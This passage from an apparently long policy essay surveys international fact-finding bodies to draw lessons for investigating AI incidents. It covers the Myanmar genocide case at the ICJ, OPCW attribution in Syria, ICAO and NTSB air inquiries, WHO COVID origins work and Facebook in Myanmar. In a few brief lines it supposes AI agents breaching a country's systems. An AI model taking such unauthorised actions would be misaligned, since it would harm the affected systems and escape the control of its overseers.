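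Myanmar refused the mission entry. The investigators, led by the Indonesian lawyer Marzuki Darusman, interviewed 875 victims and witnesses for their main report, published in August 2018, and checked the accounts against satellite images. They called 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate. They said prosecutors should investigate the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, and five other generals for genocide, and criticised Facebook's role in spreading hatred. They recommended that the Security Council refer Myanmar to the ICC. It did not, and Min Aung Hlaing seized power in a coup in 2021.

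The mission had more success with a route that did not need the Security Council. It gave its material to the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), a standing body that the Human Rights Council created in September 2018 to prepare evidence for courts. Campaigners meanwhile looked for a government willing to sue Myanmar and found The Gambia, whose justice minister, Abubacarr Tambadou, had worked as a lawyer at the Rwanda tribunal. This resembles Keck and Sikkink's boomerang, except that the foreign government used a lawsuit instead of withholding something Myanmar wanted.

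The Gambia sued Myanmar in November 2019 at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states. To hear the case, the Court had to find that a dispute between the two countries already existed, and its January 2020 order, reproduced by Justice For All, cited the mission's August 2019 report on that point. The International Court of Justice (2022) then confirmed that The Gambia could sue even though the crimes had not affected it directly, because all parties to the Genocide Convention share an interest in compliance.

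On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, the first time a state had lost such a case. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that the judges ordered Myanmar to investigate and punish those responsible, allow the Rohingya to return safely, and guarantee that it would not repeat the crimes. According to the Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026), Myanmar must report within two years on what it has done to restore the victims' position and propose compensation where it cannot do so. The amount of compensation will be settled in a later phase.

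The judgment is final and binding, but the Court cannot enforce it. Regan points out in *UN top court finds Myanmar guilty of committing genocide against Rohingya minority* that enforcement would be up to the Security Council, and any permanent member could use its veto. A spokeswoman for Myanmar's president called the ruling unfair the next day, according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling 'not fair'* (2026). Myanmar had already breached the Court's 2020 order to preserve evidence. Bangladesh still hosts more than 1.2 million refugees in the camps. The mission's findings have led to a legal obligation that no fact-finding body could have imposed, but the people they concerned have so far gained little in practice.

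The Gambia could sue only because the Genocide Convention gives the ICJ jurisdiction over disputes between its parties. States have no comparable treaty on AI incidents, and the ICJ does not hear cases against companies. Anyone who wanted to use a fact-finding report against a developer would have to take it to national courts and regulators.

### How judges weigh a fact-finding report

Judges do not have to accept a commission's findings. In its 2007 judgment on the Srebrenica massacre, the ICJ explained that the value of such a report depends on its source, the process that produced it and the quality of its contents. The Court gives more weight to a neutral source than to a partisan one, and more to the product of "a careful court or court-like process" than to an anonymous press report. It also gives more weight to undisputed facts and to admissions that harm the side making them. In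 a 2005 case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, the Court had warned that it would treat with caution any evidence that came from a single source or was prepared specially for the case.

The Srebrenica judges could rely on findings that a criminal tribunal had already tested at trial. They also gave weight to a UN Secretary-General's report. Some critics call this practice delegating the Court's own fact-finding, according to the Public International Law and Policy Group. *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (Opinio Juris, 2026) noted before the Myanmar judgment that no comparable criminal tribunal had ruled on Myanmar. The Court heard only four witnesses and one expert in person, so UN reports were most of the important evidence.

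Myanmar challenged those reports before the judges. Its representative said the mission was neither objective nor reliable, ThePrint reported, and its lawyers objected to the use of anonymous witnesses, according to Just Security. The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) devotes a part to the reliability of the reports, with separate passages on the mission, the IIMM and Myanmar's failure to cooperate.

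In the interview *The Court Has Now Opened the Door* (Becker and Trapp, 2026), Michael Becker, a specialist in human rights law at Trinity College Dublin, explained the Court's reasoning. The Court considered the independence and competence of each report's authors, their method, the quality of their evidence and whether other evidence agreed with it. It judged the mission's method rigorous and did not hold the lack of access to Myanmar against either UN body. It gave much less weight to reports and statements from campaign groups.

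The standard of proof was a harder problem, because the mission had asked whether there were reasonable grounds to conclude that an event had happened, while the ICJ requires "fully conclusive" evidence for genocide. When the Court infers genocidal intent from a pattern of conduct, that intent must be the only reasonable explanation for the conduct. The Court still accepted the mission's factual reports as generally reliable, largely because of the mission's methods and corroboration, according to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026).

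Corroboration can bridge such a gap, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a judge initially sees a 50 percent chance that soldiers massacred a village, and each source is four times as likely to report a massacre if one happened as if none did. One report raises the probability to 80 percent. A second, independent source raises it to 94 percent, and a third to more than 98 percent. But if the second and third sources only repeat the first, the probability stays at 80 percent. Judges do not calculate like this, but the example explains why they ask where a report's information came from and whether anything else supports it.

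The mission and the IIMM were not completely independent of each other, since the IIMM had inherited the mission's material. But the IIMM also took its own statements and prepared its evidence for use in criminal trials. According to the IIMM's *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*, it gave both sides nine analytical reports, 40 detailed witness statements and a few other documents. It shared a statement only if the witness consented and it judged that doing so would put nobody at risk, and it blacked out identifying details where necessary. The Court gave this material considerable weight.

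The judges separated the UN investigators' factual findings from their legal conclusions. They gave no weight to the investigators' view that the facts amounted to genocide and decided that question themselves. The investigators had identified four of the five acts that can constitute genocide. According to Aceris Law, the Court found three and did not accept that Myanmar had deliberately imposed living conditions meant to destroy the group. It also rejected a claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited private individuals to commit genocide. A commission that wants a court to use its work therefore gains little by applying a legal label such as genocide, though the label may help it attract public attention.

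Myanmar's refusal to cooperate counted against it. In 1949, in a case about British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters, the ICJ held that a state without access to the evidence could have "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact". In 2026, the judges applied the same idea to matters that were largely or exclusively within Myanmar's knowledge. The Gambia still had to prove its case, but Myanmar could not keep investigators out and then defeat their findings just by pointing to the resulting gaps.

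This is probably the most useful part of the judgment for thinking about AI developers. If a court is willing to draw conclusions from missing evidence, keeping fewer logs benefits a developer less than the cost model implied. But the rule only helps once a court has jurisdiction and some evidence from elsewhere supports the inference.

Three of the dissenting judges, Xue, Sebutinde and Nolte, thought the majority had relied too heavily on the UN reports. Becker found the Court's assessment careful on the whole, though he conceded that some parts of the reports might be open to criticism. Investigators also cannot aim for a fixed standard of proof. Bills (2025) concluded in a doctoral thesis at Lund University, *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ*, that the Court states and applies its standards inconsistently. National courts have their own rules, and some exclude statements from witnesses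 whom the other side cannot question.

### A commission that needs consent to begin

The Human Rights Council created the North Korea, Gaza and Myanmar inquiries over the objections of the governments concerned. The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, by contrast, usually cannot begin an investigation without consent. States provided for it in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on the conduct of war. It has had 15 members ready to investigate serious violations since 1991, when enough states had accepted its authority.

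More than 70 states have agreed in advance that the commission may investigate complaints against them by other states that have done the same. In every other case it needs the consent of the parties. It may not publish its findings unless all the parties to the conflict ask it to. Many of the states most often at war never accepted its authority, and Russia withdrew its acceptance in 2019. States that accepted its authority have been reluctant to accuse one another.

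In October 2015 an American aircraft destroyed a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. MSF asked the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission to investigate, and the commission offered its services to the American and Afghan governments. Neither government gave the consent the commission needed. The United States investigated its own forces instead.

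The commission began its first investigation in 2017, 26 years after it was ready to start. A vehicle belonging to monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) had exploded in eastern Ukraine, killing an American paramedic. The OSCE asked the commission to lead a forensic inquiry under a special agreement, outside the commission's normal procedure for complaints between states. The investigators concluded that the vehicle had hit a recently laid anti-vehicle mine and that the OSCE had probably not been the target. They did not assess who was criminally responsible. Consent was easier to get because the OSCE wanted answers and the inquiry did not threaten any government with prosecution.

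States also had other places to take their complaints, so this record does not prove that requiring consent makes a body useless. Britain and Russia consented in 1904 when each had a reason to want a finding, but the existence of a standing body does not create such a reason. An AI incident commission that needed a developer's consent for every inquiry would probably investigate more of the accidents that developers want explained than of the decisions they want to keep private.

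### What these histories can and cannot establish

Case histories are useful for tracing the path from a report to a decision. Resolution 1593 took note of the Darfur commission's report and adopted its main recommendation. The Human Rights Council asked for the Seoul office after Kirby's commission had proposed one. In the Myanmar case, readers can trace particular facts from the investigators' interviews to the judgment. These documents show that people in power used the reports, which timing alone could not show.

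It is much harder to say what would have happened without these commissions. The Gambia might have sued using journalism and campaigners' reports, but the Court gave such material much less weight, so the case would probably have been weaker. For Darfur, the Security Council might have created a new tribunal. Nobody outside Israel's government can separate the Goldstone mission's influence on the new military orders from that of the army's own reviews.

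Four cases also cannot show how often inquiries succeed. People remember the commissions that led to a court case or a public quarrel, but many others submitted reports that hardly anyone used. Darfur and Myanmar alone would therefore give too favourable an impression.

Selection can also make inquiries look less effective than they are, because the UN tends to send them where abuse is severe and the government will not investigate itself. Suppose that, without an inquiry, 50 percent of governments with moderate problems improve within five years, but only 5 percent of those with severe problems do. Suppose also that an inquiry raises the second figure to 15 percent. If the UN investigates only the severe cases, someone comparing the two groups will see improvement in 15 percent of the investigated countries and 50 percent of the others, and could wrongly conclude that inquiries do harm.

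The selection might work differently for AI companies. Investigators can look only into incidents that somebody has noticed and disclosed, so the developers with the best monitoring may face the most inquiries. Companies may also have less to lose by complying. The government leaders in these cases risked prison or the loss of power, while a developer that moves a test onto an isolated network gives up only money and time. Commissions' poor record of changing how governments behave may therefore understate what an inquiry could achieve with a company, if someone with power over the company is willing to use the inquiry's findings.

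## Technical investigations of chemical attacks, air accidents and disease outbreaks

Investigating an AI breach would be more like investigating an air crash than documenting an atrocity. Specialists would have to interpret evidence that soon disappears, and the party under investigation would own most of the records. Chemical weapons inspectors, air accident investigators and epidemiologists already work under these conditions.

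### Syria: from a barred question to a lost vote

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Syria joined the convention in 2013. After repeated allegations of chlorine attacks on rebel-held towns, the OPCW's director-general announced a fact-finding mission on 29 April 2014. The OPCW (2014) reported that Syria consented to the mission and agreed its terms of reference. The mission could determine whether someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, but according to the OPCW, its mandate did not include identifying who had done so.

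Chlorine is hard to investigate because it has many civilian uses and does not persist, so the mission wanted to reach the sites quickly. It planned to start near Damascus, but on 19 May it heard of a new attack on Kafr Zeita, a town in Hama province, and decided to go there instead. Two doctors in the town offered clinical records and blood samples taken just after the attack. The government and the opposition both promised in writing to cease fire on 27 May. That day, a roadside bomb hit the convoy and gunmen briefly held some of the team, and the mission never reached the town. It then worked mainly from interviews outside Syria, and in September 2014 it reported that chlorine had been used repeatedly.

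The mission had not said who was responsible, but witnesses described helicopters, and only the government had helicopters. In August 2015 the UN Security Council, including Syria's ally Russia, voted unanimously to create a second body, the Joint Investigative Mechanism, to identify those responsible "to the greatest extent feasible". The fact sheet *OPCW – UN Joint Investigative Mechanism* (2018) describes a panel of three with 23 staff. The mechanism could investigate only incidents in which the fact-finding mission had already found that chemical use was at least likely.

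The mechanism blamed Syrian forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and the Islamic State group for others. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have imposed sanctions over these findings. The OPCW's Executive Council, on which no member has a veto, had already taken the first, small action on the findings by condemning Syria and ordering inspections twice a year at two research sites.

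On 4 April 2017, sarin, a nerve agent, killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase three days later, more than six months before the mechanism reported. On 24 October, two days before the report was due, Russia vetoed a renewal of the mechanism's mandate. Gulf Times reported that Russia wanted to discuss the findings before voting. The report blamed the Syrian government. Russia rejected the report's legitimacy and demanded reforms, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*, and vetoed renewal again on 16 November. The next day it blocked a 30-day extension that twelve of the fifteen Security Council members supported (United Nations, 2017), and the mechanism closed that night.

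Supporters of attribution then took the question to a body without vetoes. Eleven countries called a special session of all OPCW members in June 2018, and Britain proposed that the organisation's own staff identify the attackers. Russia argued that only the Security Council could attribute responsibility, and Iran argued that the Convention gave OPCW staff no right to do so. McLeish recounts in *Chemical weapons* that the proposal passed by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. This exceeded the two-thirds of votes cast that the Convention requires.

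The losing side then opposed a budget that would pay for the new work. In October, the budget won 27 votes in the 41-member Executive Council, one short of the number it needed, and it passed only when the full membership voted in November. McLeish also describes how Dutch intelligence officers caught a Russian military team near the OPCW's headquarters in April 2018, preparing to break into its networks.

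The Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. Syria refused to let it in. In April 2020 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin twice and chlorine once on Ltamenah, another town in Hama, in March 2017. The team cannot assign criminal responsibility or even make a final finding that a state has broken the Convention. Its finding gained force through a sequence of decisions by member states:

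- In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind the three attacks, declare anything else it still had, and correct its original declaration.
- In October the director-general reported that Syria had done none of this.
- In April 2021 the full membership suspended Syria's right to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office.

OPCW members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria. They had never suspended a country before, according to *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021). *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (OPCW, 2021) relied on a clause of the Convention that permits suspension when a state fails to meet a request within a set time. The finding alone could not trigger suspension, but it justified a request with a deadline. Once the deadline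 had passed, members could establish that Syria had not met the request without settling who had carried out the attacks.

The penalty was light for a government that was usually outvoted anyway, and the government never met the three demands. In OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the Executive Council described "more than 11 years of obstruction". Reports of chemical attacks had become rare after 2018, but by then the government had retaken most of the areas it had been attacking.

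The fall of President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 ended the obstruction. The new authorities opened sites and archives, and in May 2026 the OPCW announced that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, according to Newsday (2026). This confirmed that Syria's declaration was incomplete, as the OPCW's technical staff had maintained for years. In July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, with 67 countries sponsoring the decision. Fadel Abdulghany, who heads a Syrian human rights group, points out in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (2026) that 19 of the 26 questions about the declaration were still unresolved. The original terms required Syria to complete every measure first, but the members had changed them in November 2025 so that the Council could reward progress. The prospect of regaining its rights gave the new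 government an incentive to cooperate, though it already had its own reasons, since the old government had used these weapons on Syrians who opposed it.

The attribution team's latest report (OPCW, 2026) covers a different attack on Kafr Zeita, the town the first mission failed to reach. On 1 October 2016, chlorine injured 35 people there whom the team could name. The team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the chlorine cylinder. It had Syrian government documents for the first time, but security and logistics prevented it from visiting the town, and its experts thought little evidence would remain there after so long. The cylinder was more important evidence, and the fact-finding mission had obtained it in April 2017 and kept it on OPCW premises, so laboratories could still test the corrosion inside and the paint for signs of chlorine. Experts also simulated more than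 40,000 trajectories for the team to test whether the cylinder had fallen from the air or somebody had placed it there.

The mission that secured the cylinder could not say who had dropped it, and no body with the power to assign responsibility took up the case until 2024. The mission's evidence was preserved anyway, and an AI investigator could likewise preserve evidence before anyone knows who will need it.

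### Annex 13: investigation without blame

Air accident investigation has the most developed international rules of the three fields. They are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 civil aviation treaty administered by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. ICAO cannot fine a country or an airline, and countries may notify it that they will depart from a standard. Still, most countries follow the Annex 13 standards.

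Under Annex 13, investigators work only to prevent further accidents and do not apportion blame or liability. Courts and prosecutors can do that separately. This is meant to encourage pilots and engineers to speak more freely, since investigators are not building a case against them. The annex also restricts the release of cockpit recordings and witness statements unless a competent authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm.

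The country where an air accident happens leads the investigation. If the aircraft came down in international waters, the country that registered it leads. The lead country can hand the investigation to another country, as Ukraine did when it asked the Netherlands to investigate the loss of Malaysia Airlines flight 17 in 2014. The countries that registered, operated, designed and manufactured the aircraft may each appoint a representative, who can examine the wreckage, see the evidence, suggest questions and bring advisers from the companies involved. A country that lost citizens has narrower rights, including visiting the scene and receiving the final report.

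If a Boeing aircraft crashes in Indonesia, Indonesia leads the investigation, American investigators have the right to take part, and Boeing's engineers attend as advisers to the American team. This gives the inquiry access to the company's knowledge without giving the company control. Under a similar arrangement for AI, if an agent breached a country's systems, that country could lead the inquiry, and the developer's home country and engineers would take part.

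The annex also sets a timetable. Investigators issue a preliminary report within 30 days. They later send a draft of the final report to the participating countries, which have 60 days to comment. The lead country must either amend the draft or, if the commenting country wishes, append the comments. It should publish the final report within twelve months if possible, and otherwise must issue a statement on each anniversary of the accident. A country that receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to reply with what it has done, what it is considering or why it will do nothing.

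The right to comment exposes disagreement as well as resolving it. The NTSB, the American accident investigator, thought that Ethiopia's investigation of the 2019 crash of a Boeing 737 MAX had given too little attention to the crew's performance. Ethiopia's final report left out the NTSB's latest comments, and the NTSB published them itself. Readers could then compare two expert accounts based on the same flight recorders. Goldstone's critics could not make such a comparison for Gaza, because Israel had withheld its evidence.

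### Korean Air Lines 007: an account revised ten years later

Annex 13 is based on the assumption that everyone wants to know why an aircraft crashed. When a government has brought one down on purpose, ICAO's governing council can order a special fact-finding investigation instead. Such an investigation has no more power to obtain evidence than a UN commission does.

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 near Sakhalin Island, killing all 269 people on board. The Boeing 747 had strayed hundreds of kilometres off its route from Anchorage to Seoul and crossed Soviet territory. The Soviet government at first denied knowing what had happened to the plane, then called it a spy plane. ICAO's investigators had three months to work, without wreckage or flight recorders, and they depended on the Soviet Union's account for most of what its forces had done.

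The investigators reported in December 1983 that they had found no sign that the crew knew they were off course. They thought it most likely that the crew had either left the autopilot holding a constant compass heading when it should have been following the navigation computers, or entered the aircraft's starting position with a ten-degree error. They also concluded that Soviet forces had assumed they were following an intelligence aircraft and had not made every effort to identify it.

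Soviet divers had found the recorders within about two months of the attack. In a memo that Russia later released, the defence minister and the head of the KGB advised the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, to keep the discovery secret, partly because each side could use the recordings to support its own version. Russia gave the tapes to ICAO in January 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and ICAO completed its investigation that year. The data showed that the aircraft had flown a constant magnetic heading for more than five hours, which fitted the first explanation and ruled out the second. ICAO also learned that the fighter's warning shots had contained no tracer rounds, contrary to Soviet officials' claims, so the airliner's crew probably never saw them.

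The first investigators had therefore been right about the main point and honest about what they could not settle. By hiding the recorders, the Soviet Union kept one question open for a decade, but it did not escape ICAO's criticism.

Governments also acted before the full facts were known. In May 1984 ICAO's members unanimously adopted Article 3 bis, an amendment to the Chicago Convention which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. It did not get enough ratifications to take effect until 1998. The first report gave the delegates a common account, but the deaths had created most of the pressure. Two weeks after the attack, before ICAO's investigators had found anything, President Reagan had announced that civil aircraft could use the American GPS satellites.

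### Ryanair 4978: a missing witness

On 23 May 2021, controllers in Minsk told the crew of a Ryanair flight from Athens to Vilnius that there was a bomb on board. A Belarusian fighter accompanied the aircraft to Minsk, where no bomb was found and police arrested two passengers, the opposition journalist Roman Protasevich and his companion.

ICAO's council ordered an investigation four days later. Belarus let the investigators come to Minsk and gave them some records, but it did not produce the controller who had spoken to the crew. Officials said he had not returned from his summer leave and that they did not know where he was. In January 2022 the investigators reported that the bomb threat was deliberately false, but that they could not attribute it to any person or state.

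The air traffic controller had left for Poland, where prosecutors questioned him. He gave ICAO's team recordings and an account of what had happened inside the control centre. In its updated report of July 2022, the team stated that senior Belarusian officials had directed the diversion, and ICAO's council condemned the government of Belarus. The controller's evidence had allowed the team to attribute the hoax to a state. In an AI case, an engineer who had watched the test run might provide similar evidence.

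The finding came too late to cause the most serious penalties. The European Union had banned Belarusian airlines from its airspace within two weeks of the diversion and added further sanctions in June 2021, more than a year before the attribution. American prosecutors charged four Belarusian officials with conspiracy to commit aircraft piracy in January 2022, the same month as the first, inconclusive report. ICAO, of which Belarus was itself a member, added an account that other governments could cite without relying on the EU or the United States, though Belarus did not accept it.

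After Khan Shaykhun, flight 007 and flight 4978, governments that were sure who was responsible acted within days or weeks, before the investigators reported. Findings mattered more at the OPCW, where a large group of less committed countries had to agree on a response.

### The NTSB and what its acceptance rate measures

Because the NTSB has compulsory access but no enforcement power, it shows what access adds on its own.

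In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew off a Boeing 737 MAX over Oregon. Investigators soon found that workers had left out four bolts meant to hold it in place. They looked for a record of who had opened the panel at the factory, but Boeing had none, so even the NTSB's subpoena power could not produce one. Two months after the accident, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told a Senate committee that Boeing had still not given her the names of the 25 people on the door crew. Boeing supplied them the same day. The NTSB could have subpoenaed the names, but a public complaint from an agency known to have that power was faster.

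The NTSB normally invites manufacturers and airlines to join its investigations as parties because they know the equipment. Parties must follow its rules and may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them. When Boeing discussed unpublished details of the door investigation with reporters in June 2024, the NTSB cut off the company's access to the investigative information. The NTSB could do without Boeing's goodwill because it could subpoena whatever it still needed. A body that depends on consent would find it much harder to punish such a breach.

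The aircraft's cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound and had recorded over the accident. The NTSB had recommended 25-hour recorders in 2018. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, later proposed them for new aircraft but resisted fitting them to existing ones. Congress required them on both in May 2024. Homendy had emphasized the lost recording in her public briefings, so the NTSB probably deserves some credit, but its recommendation became a requirement only after a second incident and through legislation.

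The NTSB reports that recipients have acted acceptably on more than 80 percent of its recommendations since it began work in 1967. There are several reasons not to treat this figure as the rate at which recipients follow the recommendations of a body without enforcement power.

The rate covers only recommendations that the NTSB has closed, and one that a recipient is still resisting can stay open for years. It also counts alternative measures that the NTSB considers good enough, and long delays do not lower it. The NTSB first called for automatic systems to stop trains after a collision in Connecticut in 1969. Congress required them on main lines in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and railways finished installing them at the end of 2020. Counting that recommendation as accepted leaves out the five decades of accidents before it took effect.

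A deeper problem, which Downs and colleagues raised about treaties, is that recipients might have made the recommended changes anyway. Companies often begin fixing a fault before anyone formally recommends it. Suppose, using invented figures, that investigators make 100 recommendations, of which 20 remain open and recipients adopt 66 of the other 80. The published acceptance rate would be about 83 percent. If recipients would have made 40 of those 66 changes anyway, the recommendations altered conduct in 26 cases. If half of those 26 also needed a new law or a regulator's order, only 13 show influence without compulsion. The true share could be higher or lower, but the published rate would still be about 83 percent.

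A better measure would track the recommendations that recipients first rejected and what later changed their minds. Congress changed their minds about the voice recorders and the train controls.

### COVID-19: the data that never came

In May 2020 the World Health Organization's member states asked it to help identify the source of the virus that causes COVID-19. The WHO cannot demand a country's records or enter without permission, so it negotiated terms with China that summer. An international team arrived in Wuhan in January 2021, more than a year after the first known cases. On 1 January 2020 the authorities had closed and disinfected the Huanan market, which many of the first patients had visited.

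The team spent four weeks in the city, two of them in quarantine. Seventeen international and 17 Chinese experts conducted the study jointly and had to agree on its text. Chinese scientists had done most of the work, and the visitors largely reviewed their results. The visitors asked for the individual records of 174 early patients but received summaries. In March 2021 the joint team reported that the virus had probably reached people from bats through another animal, and called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely".

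Almost nobody outside the team treated the question as settled. On the day of publication the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the international experts had struggled to get raw data and that the laboratory hypothesis needed more investigation. Fourteen governments, including the United States, Britain and Japan, complained of delay and a lack of access to original data. As in the earlier Bayesian example, a clearance based on material from the party under suspicion persuaded few people.

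In July 2021 the WHO proposed a second phase that included audits of laboratories, but China rejected the plan. The WHO then set up a standing group of outside experts, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens. In early 2023 scientists abroad noticed that Chinese researchers had uploaded genetic sequences from swabs taken at the Huanan market three years before. Some swabs contained both the virus and DNA from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. The Chinese researchers soon had the data removed from public view.

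The advisory group judged in its June 2025 report that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal origin, either directly from bats or through another species. It could not exclude a laboratory accident, which it said it had been unable to investigate properly. China had not supplied hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, detailed information on the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information on the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. The group had also asked other governments for the intelligence behind their public statements on the origin, but had not received it. One member resigned shortly before publication, and three asked the group to take their names off the report.

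The advisory group listed what it had requested and not received more clearly than the 2021 team had, so readers could see which conclusions the gaps affected. Such a list preserves an investigator's credibility, but it did not produce the data. Unlike the judges in the Myanmar case, the group had no rule that let it draw conclusions from a refusal. There is no such rule in science, because a government may withhold records either because they are damaging or because it withholds records of every kind.

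### Access, speed, attribution and the duty to reply

The table compares the cases. Times run from the event to the report.

| Investigation | Access to evidence | Speed | Attribution | Duty to reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW team on Ltamenah | No entry; samples, witnesses and imagery from elsewhere | 3 years | Yes, to the Syrian air force | Only once the Executive Council set a 90-day deadline |
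| ICAO on flight 007 | No wreckage or recorders until 1993 | 3 months, completed after almost 10 years | Attacker already known; cause of the detour settled in 1993 | None |
| ICAO on flight 4978 | Partial; key witness missing at first | 8 months, updated after 14 | Only in the update | None |
| NTSB accident investigation | Compulsory within the United States | Usually 1 to 2 years | Causes, without legal liability | 90 days for the Secretary of Transportation |
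| WHO study and advisory group on COVID-19 | By agreement; raw data withheld | 15 months, then 5½ years | None | None |

Access to the site did not by itself determine how quickly investigators reported. ICAO produced its first report on flight 007 in three months with hardly any physical evidence, because much of what it needed was in other countries' radar and radio records. The OPCW took three years over Ltamenah, largely because no body had the power to attribute responsibility for attacks between November 2017 and June 2018, and the new team then had to start from nothing. A permanent team would have saved the OPCW more time than a visit to the site.

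Attribution succeeded when investigators could get evidence the suspect did not control. Syrian survivors and rescue workers carried samples and videos across the border, and a Belarusian air traffic controller emigrated. Attribution failed in Wuhan, where institutions that answered to one government held nearly all the evidence that could settle the matter. AI breaches fall between these cases, because victims and cloud providers have some logs, but usually only the developer has the instructions it gave its agents and the agents' reasoning.

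### Whether aviation depends on its regulators and insurers

Sceptics can fairly object that aviation investigators get results only because others can ground aircraft. Investigators hardly need powers of their own when their reports reach regulators who can turn a recommendation into a binding order, courts that can award damages, and insurers without whose cover an airline cannot fly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers gave a week's notice that they were withdrawing most cover for war and terrorism, and governments had to step in to keep airlines operating.

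The objection is largely right about costly recommendations. The voice recorders and the train controls both needed a law. No regulator that Belarus would obey backed ICAO's findings on flight 4978, and the findings led to no identifiable change in Belarus.

But the system has also failed with regulators and insurers present. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia. Within a month Indonesian investigators published a preliminary report describing how the aircraft had repeatedly pushed its nose down because of a faulty sensor. By then the FAA had ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault, and that December its analysts estimated that without a fix the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and insurers kept covering it. A second crash, in Ethiopia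 in March 2019, brought the death toll to 346.

Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft within three days, again before investigators had reported. But they needed a finding to decide when flights could resume, because they could not judge whether Boeing had fixed the problem until they knew what it was. The aircraft did not return to American passenger service until late 2020, after Boeing had changed the software to compare two sensors and to stop repeatedly overriding the pilots.

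Aviation has developed systems of investigation and enforcement over decades, and frontier AI developers face weaker versions of both. The EU's AI Office can demand information and impose fines under European law. However, no treaty requires developers to insure against the damage their agents do abroad, whereas the 1999 Montreal Convention requires countries to make their airlines carry such insurance.

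## International inquiries that named companies

Since 2000, several UN inquiries have named companies as well as governments and armed groups. The investigators could not fine a company, and they could read its records only with its permission. These cases are a closer precedent for AI developers than the commissions on Darfur or North Korea, because the accused had customers, investors and competitors. But journalists and campaigners were usually pressing the same companies at the same time, so the order of events matters in judging an inquiry's influence.

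### Facebook in Myanmar

In 2012 only about 1 percent of people in Myanmar used the internet. Then the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2, and mobile operators let customers use Facebook without paying for data. By 2018 Facebook had 18 million active users there but had hired few people who could read their posts. Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) describes one Burmese-speaking reviewer in 2014 and about four in 2015, for 7.3 million users. An Australian filmmaker warned a Facebook vice-president about hate speech in November 2013, and a researcher and a technology entrepreneur gave talks about it at the company's headquarters in 2015.

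The army's campaign against the Rohingya in August 2017 brought much more attention. In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, chair of the UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar, told the Human Rights Council that social media had played a "determining role", Time reported. A few weeks later Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in an interview that the company's systems had caught messages inciting violence the previous September. Six Myanmar civil society organizations (2018) replied in an open letter that they had found the messages themselves and emailed Facebook, after the messages had spread across the country for three days. "We believe your system, in this case, was us," they wrote. Zuckerberg apologised within days, according to *Zuckerberg Was Called Out Over Myanmar Violence. Here's His Apology* (Roose and Mozur, 2018), and told US senators that Facebook was hiring dozens more Burmese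 speakers.

On 15 August Reuters published its investigation, which found more than 1,000 hateful posts, comments and images still online. The next day Facebook admitted that it had been "too slow" (Arab News, *Facebook says it was ‘too slow’ to fight hate speech in Myanmar*, 2018). According to Su's *Update on Myanmar* (2018), the company already had more than 60 Myanmar language experts reviewing content and planned to have at least 100 by the end of the year. It had also started removing false news that could contribute to imminent violence and banned several anti-Muslim monks and organisations.

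The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar*, published on 27 August 2018, called Facebook's response "slow and ineffective", though improved in recent months. The investigators wanted an independent examination of how far posts had led to violence, and they regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on hate speech in Myanmar. Within hours of the report's publication, Facebook banned 20 individuals and organisations, including the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, and a military television network. According to Firstpost, a spokeswoman said Facebook had never before banned a country's military or political leaders.

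The mission only partly explains these measures, although Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018) treated them as a response to it. Facebook (2018) removed 52 pages that day, but it found 46 of them through its own investigation into pages that secretly spread the army's messages, and it must have begun that investigation earlier. The mission's influence is easier to see in the ban on the generals. Facebook cited the mission's evidence against many of those it banned, and less than two weeks earlier its published list of banned "hate figures" had contained monks but no generals. The mission probably gave Facebook a reason it could cite for banning an army chief, and probably also determined when the ban happened.

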